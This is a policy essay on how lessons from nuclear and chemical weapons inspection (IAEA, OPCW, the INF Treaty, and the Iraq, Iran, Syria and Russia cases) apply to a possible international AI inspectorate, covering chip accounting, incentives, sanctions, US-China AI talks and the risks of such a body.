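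If a nuclear plant's accounts are 8 kg short, the missing material may be stolen, stuck in the pipes or just a measurement error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore check more than the accounts. They install cameras and seals, and compare each building with the design the state submitted, according to a tutorial by the non-profit NTI.

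An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, helps inspectors look for undeclared material. States that accept it also report on sites such as uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by mid-2025.

The IAEA limits its findings to what it could check. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, all of which had the Additional Protocol. Another 61 states had the protocol, but the agency was still checking them for undeclared activities, and 31 states did not have it. For both of these groups, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

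The IAEA has a core group of just over 275 inspectors. According to the agency, its staff carried out 3,136 verifications over 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 11 days for each of some 1,300 sites. They also maintained 1,376 cameras and verified 26,000 seals. The regular safeguards budget in 2022 was €152 million.

The IAEA has much less power over the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed. They choose which civilian facilities to open to inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards. Two of the five are the United States and China, where an AI inspectorate would need its strongest powers.

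### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has bound all its members equally since 1997, great powers included, and 193 states have joined. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors watched eight countries destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last munitions in July 2023. Inspectors also make routine visits to commercial chemical plants, around 240 in a normal year before the pandemic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the inspectorate at about 100 people.

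Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, so a few powerful allies of the suspected state can't block it. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and must let it into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. To protect unrelated secrets, the state may cover equipment and log off computers, a practice known as managed access.

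The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the strongest right of inspection in any worldwide treaty, yet no state used it in the convention's first 28 years. Accusing another state is politically risky, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

### The INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries inspected each other instead of using an international inspectorate. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and the limit later fell to 10. Together they had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991.

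Each side could also keep 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk could still legally make a long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20. The American inspectors checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-rayed only the section of a missile where the two types differed. This showed them which type it was and revealed little else about the design.

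Mutual inspection suits two rivals better than a large group of countries. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors about half the time. Mutual inspection among all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would require 18,528 pairings.

### Iraq

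Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors visited declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year. They counted the reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors' routine access covered only agreed points in the declared plants. The agency could in theory request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so.

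After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks that were carrying away enrichment equipment. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had also planned to seize the safeguarded fuel and make one bomb from it before anyone could react.

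Inspectors dismantled Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and its discovery led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. Agreeing on the reform took six years, even though almost everyone accepted that the old rules had failed.

Even after inspection improved, governments did not always act on its findings. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators afterwards found no revived programme either.

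### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA had never inspected. Syria had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. It cleared the site, then let inspectors visit once, and they found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) mentions renewed inspection efforts in Syria.

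The chemical case began more successfully. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, other countries' ships carried most of them away for destruction within a year. But the government had kept some agents and went on using chemical weapons.

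Inspectors investigated attacks in Syria and found evidence of sarin and chlorine. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for several of them, and Russia then vetoed the team's renewal. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that stronger action stalled in the Security Council because Russia could veto it.

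Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors in. The OPCW then said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, beyond the 26 the old government had declared. Inspectors had been right that the declaration was incomplete, but had not known how much was missing.

### Iran

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974, but inspectors learned of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz only after an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions helped bring about the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran cut its stock of uranium and accepted much more inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step,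 and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and the agency had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, by the agency's yardstick of 25 kg per bomb.

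The agency had also spent years investigating uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three of these sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors.

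Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed to new inspection procedures in September and cancelled them in November. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency couldn't send inspectors inside. It has never learned the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, and inspectors had to stop work again.

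Damage only partly explains the lack of access. Thirteen declared facilities escaped the attacks of June 2025, yet by June 2026 the agency could report on the condition of only the units at the Bushehr nuclear power station. Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while its enemies threaten the sites. After Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) raised hopes that June, but inspectors did not get back into the bombed plants.

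The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The agency's statute required this step once the Board had found a breach, but the Board had delayed it for 15 months to give Iran time to cooperate. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments said of the agency's staff: "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same." Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China, which voted against the Board's resolution, can veto it.

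In mid-November the IAEA asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that Bushehr was the only plant the agency had inspected in the previous quarter. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

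Iran's behaviour may be a pretext, but other governments will have noticed that declared plants were among the first targets. A state that feared attack would be more reluctant to tell an AI inspectorate where its data centres are.

### Russia

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, but the ban remained in force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which U.S. intelligence agencies had discovered. Russia denied it. Even if inspectors had still been at Votkinsk, they would not have seen the missile, because another manufacturer made it elsewhere. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

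In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed the poison's identity, and Western countries expelled Russian diplomats.

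The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine. Wasil points out that the OPCW opened no official investigation. It did test samples from the front at Ukraine's request and found a riot-control gas that the convention bans in warfare, but its task didn't include identifying who had used it.

### Missed violations and unpunished ones

| Case | Did inspectors find the violation? | What followed |
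|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Only after a war | Disarmament under UN orders |
| Syria's suspected reactor | No, Israel found it first | Israeli bombing, then no action by the Security Council |
| Syria's chemical weapons | They confirmed attacks but missed many suspected sites | Suspended voting rights; Russia shielded Syria in the Council |
| Iran before 2002 | No, exiles exposed it | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
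| Iran since 2019 | Yes, mostly | War, lost access and a late report to the Council |
| Russia's missile | No inspections were left | The United States withdrew from the treaty |
| Russia's nerve agent | Only after somebody used it | Expulsions and sanctions by individual countries |

Inspectors usually missed violations at undeclared sites. In several of these cases, defectors, exiles and intelligence agencies provided the first clue, and inspectors then established whether it was true. Inspectors have sometimes caught false declarations themselves, as in 1992, when IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But an AI inspectorate that could not receive tips from insiders or foreign governments would probably miss most secret sites.

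Wider rights of access can reduce such failures, as the Additional Protocol did, but they don't prevent a veto in the Security Council. Since 2019, inspectors have supplied most of the relevant facts about Iran, and governments have disagreed about how to respond.

These cases also make inspection look worse than it is. Inspectors find nothing wrong in most countries in most years, and nobody can count the governments that dropped plans for weapons because they expected inspectors to catch them.

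### Chips and uranium

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, favours an international inspectorate for AI. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that it would have one advantage over nuclear inspection, because chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear material. The supply of advanced chips depends on two companies, TSMC and ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons and a tenth may follow.

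The comparison is a little unfair because it sets suppliers of chips against owners of bombs. But Brundage is probably right about new supply. Many countries can mine uranium, and more than a dozen have enriched it, whereas AI chips have no natural source.

Chips already sold are a different matter. An AI inspectorate could define its own equivalent of 25 kg of uranium-235, as the number of chips that could reach a forbidden 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. At the speed and utilisation of the invented Northfield data centre, that number is:

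10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000) ≈ 7,900 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a million chips would remain unaccounted for after careful tracing. That would be about 125 of these quantities. Chips scattered among ordinary owners are less dangerous than a stolen stockpile, but a gap that large would alarm nuclear inspectors.

A threshold measured in chips would also have to keep falling. The IAEA has used its 25 kg figure for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. If the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every eight months, an ability that requires 7,900 chips today would require about 1,000 of the same chips in two years.

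### Models that anyone can copy

Removing any of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium from a store leaves less uranium there. A large AI model might fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so the closing stock in the IAEA's equation would not change.

Brundage suggests that inspectors could still check that nobody carries models out of data centres on such drives. This might work at a few guarded sites, but it would be closer to bank vault security than to nuclear accounting, and it couldn't recover a model that had already been taken.

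He also expects a "last mile" problem. In Iran, inspectors could measure enrichment, but American and Israeli officials disagreed about whether the leadership had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had turned off a safety feature to speed up its automated research.

### Civilian use

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think civilian use makes AI harder to inspect, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian purpose. The contrast is weaker for other chemicals and for nuclear plants. Chlorine is used to purify water, but Syrian forces have also dropped it on towns. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 5% for power station fuel or to about 90% for a bomb.

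Nuclear and chemical inspectors have physical materials to measure. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can test a uranium sample and find that it is enriched to 60%, and a state can't easily dispute the result. No instrument gives a comparable reading of how dangerous an AI model is, so an AI inspectorate would have to defend judgements as well as measurements.

### The speed of change

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including newly invented ones. The lists that guide routine inspections have changed more slowly. Members added the Novichok agents to them only in November 2019, 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning and more than two decades after a Russian chemist revealed that such agents existed.

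An inspection can also arrive too late. Brundage says the 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate after a breach. He thinks the equivalent period for AI could be months but might be hours or less. Under the chemical convention, a country given the shortest notice can hold off a challenge inspection until about five days after that notice. Northfield could complete 17 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Deleting a log takes minutes, whereas destroying a chemical stockpile in five days is difficult and leaves traces.

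Brundage hopes that AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but that will depend on how far inspectors can trust the auditors. METR and Redwood Research used AI agents to examine the Hugging Face attack and rated the agents' judgement well below a human researcher's.

### Private owners

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments develop nuclear weapons and keep them locked up, while private companies lead AI development. The American government has less control over these companies, and it may hesitate to restrain them because it wants their technology for its armed forces. Commercial interests may also distort the advice of AI experts more than they distorted that of nuclear scientists on government programmes.

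States own nuclear and chemical weapons, but private firms run many of the power stations and most of the chemical plants that inspectors visit. Soviet inspectors spent years at a Utah factory that belonged to a private company, Hercules. During the negotiations on the chemical convention, governments ran trial inspections at commercial plants, and the American chemical industry later lobbied for ratification.

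AI companies might cooperate for similar reasons if inspections were predictable and protected their secrets. But their secrets are easier to steal than a chemical plant's, and some governments would also regard them as military secrets.

### Whether the comparison misleads

McNamara reports that critics consider nuclear analogies a distraction from designing rules that fit AI. He disagrees and thinks the Cold War offers ideas beyond inspection. One is graduated reciprocation, in which one rival makes a small concession and waits for the other to match it before making a larger one. For example, the United States might open an old training run to Chinese experts and ask for the same in return. He also warns that leaders who describe AI as an arms race encourage each other to take risks.

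Wasil's doubts are more about politics than technology. The IAEA was founded after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. He also argues that no inspectorate can make a great power comply once it has changed its mind. He still mildly favours an agreement because it could give researchers more time to work on safety, and 10 or 30 years might be enough.

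The critics seem right that inspectors could not account for models as they account for uranium, but the comparison with nuclear inspection is much more useful for chips and data centres. It may be most misleading about who gets inspected. The IAEA mainly checks countries that gave up nuclear weapons while others kept them, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the leading powers from the start. The INF Treaty is a better precedent for that.

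### Features an AI body could copy

The INF Treaty's permanent monitoring would suit the few factories that make advanced AI chips. A small team at each gate could record the number and destination of chips leaving, without seeing how the factory made them. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which isn't a UN member, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites there under an agreement that includes the United States. An AI treaty could also copy the clauses in which each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in bilateral treaties, and think they would benefit a multilateral one.

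The best feature of the OPCW is probably its voting rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. States have been afraid to request one, so the AI body's own staff should also be able to start inspections. The body could use a broad ban with technical lists, provided that experts could update the lists without a diplomatic conference. Managed access would need changes, because an AI inspector can't do much if the host has logged off the computers. The body should avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say drives away experienced staff.

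An AI inspectorate could adopt the IAEA's fixed detection goals, seals, cameras and access to undeclared sites. Companies could make inspection cheaper by designing new data centres with it in mind, as Madden recommends for nuclear plants in *Viewpoint*. The IAEA also publishes what it could not check, which is just as useful. Its June 2026 report on Iran lists five things it could not verify, including the size of the uranium stock, so no government can mistake a lack of access for a clean result.

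## Why states would join and what would happen to violators

A state that accepts inspection gives up some secrecy and some freedom to build what it likes. In return, it could get assurance that its rivals are following the same rule, access to models or chips it can't make itself, and a say in the rules. The value of this trade depends mostly on how much the state has to hide and how much it already has.

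### The bargain

Assurance that others are complying is worth most to a state with a dangerous rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will secretly break a limit on training, and that a breach would cost it $500 billion. Its expected loss is $150 billion. If inspectors would cut the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to $50 billion, so inspection is worthwhile as long as it costs the government less than $100 billion in lost secrets and delay. If they would cut the chance only to 25%, that ceiling drops to $25 billion. These invented figures show why better inspection tools would also make governments more willing to join.

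The states that are easiest to recruit have the least to inspect. Barbados, for example, has no large AI data centres, so it would give up almost nothing and would gain access and influence. The United States already has the best models, most of the chips and plenty of influence. It would gain little except assurance about China, and it has the most secrets to lose.

The nuclear bargain included access to the technology from the start. The IAEA both inspects countries and helps them use nuclear technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members a share in peaceful uses. An AI body could offer training and help with testing. Access to the most capable models is harder to promise, because attackers could use them too. The body could instead run the model itself and give each member a list of the flaws in that member's systems.

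Members would also want access that nobody could easily take away. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, describes how Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to Mythos 5 on 2 June 2026, and how the American order against foreign users cut it off ten days later. A state that accepted inspections in exchange for such access would need a promise from the supplier's government as well as from the company.

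### Britain's lost access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

The institute had already missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes that exclusion to the White House, although the reported request concerned models released three weeks later. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object to the request.

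The administration dropped the request in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When a reporter asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The US government shut out a close ally's testers without a new law or any reported threat of a penalty. Inspectors from a less friendly country would be even less likely to gain access through agreements with the companies alone.

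### Sanctions and who could block them

The mildest sanction is to publish inspectors' reports that a state broke the rule or refused them entry, and let other governments and investors judge the state for themselves. If publication required everyone's consent, the accused state could block it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, avoids this when monitoring its anti-bribery convention. A former OECD chief of staff explains in IPS Journal that its country assessments need "consensus minus one", so a country can't veto its own. Under that rule, a single ally of the accused state could still block a report, so a majority vote would be safer.

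Losing market access is more painful. Members could refuse to let companies from a violating country sell AI services to their citizens. A developer that earned $20 billion a year, 30% of it from those members, could lose $6 billion a year. This penalty would not affect a secret military project, which has no customers.

Nobody outside the group could veto such a ban, but a powerful target could retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If a ban drew similar threats, members that sell a lot to the United States might refuse to apply it.

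Denying a violator new chips would slow its next data centre but wouldn't switch off the chips it already has. The governments that host the main suppliers, above all the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could block this sanction. It is barely usable against the United States, because Nvidia designs its chips there and ASML's machines contain American parts.

Washington has already used much of this threat against China. It limits which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy and has added restrictions on renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy because China is building its own supply, though he thinks China is many years behind. If he is right on both points, a promise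 of better chips might still tempt Beijing today but will tempt it less each year.

The UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions and in principle can authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Russia and China have already used their votes to protect Syria and may do the same for Iran. In an AI case, the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, could each veto a resolution against themselves. Referral to the Council is therefore a threat mainly to countries that have no permanent seat and no permanent member willing to protect them.

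### The American position

The United States has rejected binding international limits on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In September 2026 he told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The IPS Journal article that reports this remark argues in response that governments should give an international body the experts and budget to understand AI.

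Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kommersant reports that he has also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere with American models.

The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported signs of a softer US position in October. The administration restored Britain's access, and its new task force said that developers must report security incidents. But neither step limits what an American company may train or lets a foreign inspector into a data centre.

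### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which promised another exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

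The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was under attack. But Washington can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country first needs a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff.

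*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further. It called for the November talks to settle how soon a country must report, what it must share and what would happen if it didn't. The last would be a sanction, though a very limited one, and there is no sign that the governments have agreed to it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should be involved in any major military decision. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

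It is unclear whether the formal November dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, which could mean the talks were postponed or held quietly. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

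Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the US-China AI dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing before release, a much weaker commitment than a duty to test. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

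### China's organisation

China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Arab 48 counted ten African and twelve Asian members.

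WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its published aims don't include inspection, limits on AI training or penalties. It attracts states mainly by offering access and a voice. Xi called it an answer to the Global South, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) says he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

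China's ambassador told the Security Council in November that China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing technology, according to El Balad's *الصين: على البشرية استخدام التقنيات الناشئة وإدارتها بطريقة مسؤولة* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, though its agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. The ambassador also objected to technology barriers and to stretching the concept of national security, which seems aimed at American chip controls. China seems much keener on international bodies than the United States is, but it has not offered to open its data centres to one.

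### Four routes

| Route | Main reason to join | Likeliest sanction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | An equal say in the rules | Publicity, then the Security Council | Slow talks and great-power vetoes |
| US-Chinese agreement that others join | Assurance about the main rival | The other side stops complying | Distrust between the two |
| Club with market access | Access to members' customers | Exclusion from the market | Retaliation by a large outsider |
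| Partnership of middle powers | A share in its own models | Loss of that share | Few chips |

A universal treaty would have the most legitimacy and leave violators the fewest places to go. But governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for about 12 years before opening it for signature in 1993, and it took effect only in 1997. The United States and China could also refuse to join, as they have with other treaties.

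An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier developers at once. No court could enforce it, so each side would have to rely on the other's fear of a renewed race. The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier discussion of companies shows when that is enough. Each side gets 3 per round if both are careful, 4 if it races against a careful rival and 2 if both race. Let δ be how much a government values the next round compared with this one. If a cheat is caught after one round and both sides race from then on, keeping the agreement is better when:

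3 ÷ (1 − δ) > 4 + 2δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ > 0.5. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, δ must exceed about 0.71, so faster inspection makes an agreement more stable. But a government that expects the next round to decide everything puts very little value on later ones, so the threat of a renewed race would not deter it.

A club would require its members to follow common rules and would restrict sales by companies that don't. Advocates of moving quickly often cite two earlier clubs, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal argues that governments created both quickly because they began with the problem and what a new body needed to do about it.

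Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973, and 16 oil-importing countries signed the International Energy Agency's founding agreement 13 months later. They promised to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a shortage. They all wanted protection from the same risk, and they didn't need the producers' consent. Without American or Chinese consent, countries that import AI could similarly pool incident reports and prepare their defences, but they could not inspect the AI producers.

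The FATF is a closer model for sanctions. The G7 governments set it up without a treaty in July 1989 to combat money laundering, and it published 40 recommendations the following April. It reviews countries' laws and how well they apply them, and lists those with serious weaknesses. The FATF doesn't fine anyone, but banks and investors avoid listed countries on their own. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that being on the milder of its two lists cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

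That pressure works because the FATF's members include the main financial centres. An AI club without the United States would be much weaker, as the FATF would be without New York. Even so, years on the FATF's blacklist have not made Iran or North Korea comply. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's requests. It also assesses laws and regulators, so its methods would suit certifying national AI regulators better than searching for hidden chips.

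As a counterexample, the same official cites the 15% minimum tax on large companies that the OECD brokered in 2021, an effort that unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States in 2025. She adds that the Basel Committee on banking works because its members are officials with much the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, so a new club would have to decide who should represent each government.

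Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey prefer a partnership in which middle powers build their own frontier models. Each country would contribute its own resources, such as Sweden's low-carbon electricity. Newer techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, though nobody has demonstrated the most promising ones at the scale of the largest models. Pooling chips would not increase Europe's total operational AI computing power, which is only about a tenth of America's.

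The partnership would not by itself restrain anyone else, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that it would not automatically be safer than a private company. But it could let inspectors into its own data centres first and show that inspection doesn't ruin a developer. The partnership depends on spreading training across many sites, which also makes training harder for inspectors to find.

Governments could combine these routes. The club seems the quickest way to get common tests and incident reports, while inspection of the largest data centres will probably need an agreement between the United States and China.

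### Who would hold the power

A limit on training could entrench the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. The leaders would keep their existing models and newcomers could not catch up, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers. Supporters can reply that the limit would bind the leaders too, and that the US government can already decide who may use or test American models. This reply answers the objection that states would have unequal rights better than the objection that some would keep an advantage, since equal limits still preserve an existing lead. Letting others catch up to the limit, as Plan A proposes, would do more to reduce that lead.

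Poorer countries have reason to fear exclusion. When the Security Council discussed AI in September, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke except member countries' representatives, according to IPS Journal. An international body could reserve seats for every region and pay for delegates' training. More members would slow decisions, but the full membership could approve the rules and the budget and leave a small technical staff to choose which sites to inspect. If the body offers poorer countries nothing, they could turn to China's organisation instead.

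The most serious objection is that the body could become dangerous. It would know where every large data centre is, and if it could also stop training, any government that captured it could cripple its rivals. The danger is greatest in designs like MAGIC, which would be both regulator and developer. An inspectorate that can inspect and report, but can't own models or shut anything down, would have much less power to abuse. States would still have to decide how to respond to its reports, which would involve delays and vetoes.

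Governments can misuse even a body with few powers. The FATF recommended that countries protect charities from terrorist financing, and some governments used this as an excuse to harass charities that criticised them. The FATF revised the recommendation in 2023 to discourage such abuse. A government could similarly cite an international AI rule to justify monitoring everyone who runs a model on a home computer. A treaty that explicitly applied only to large data centres would make that excuse harder to use.
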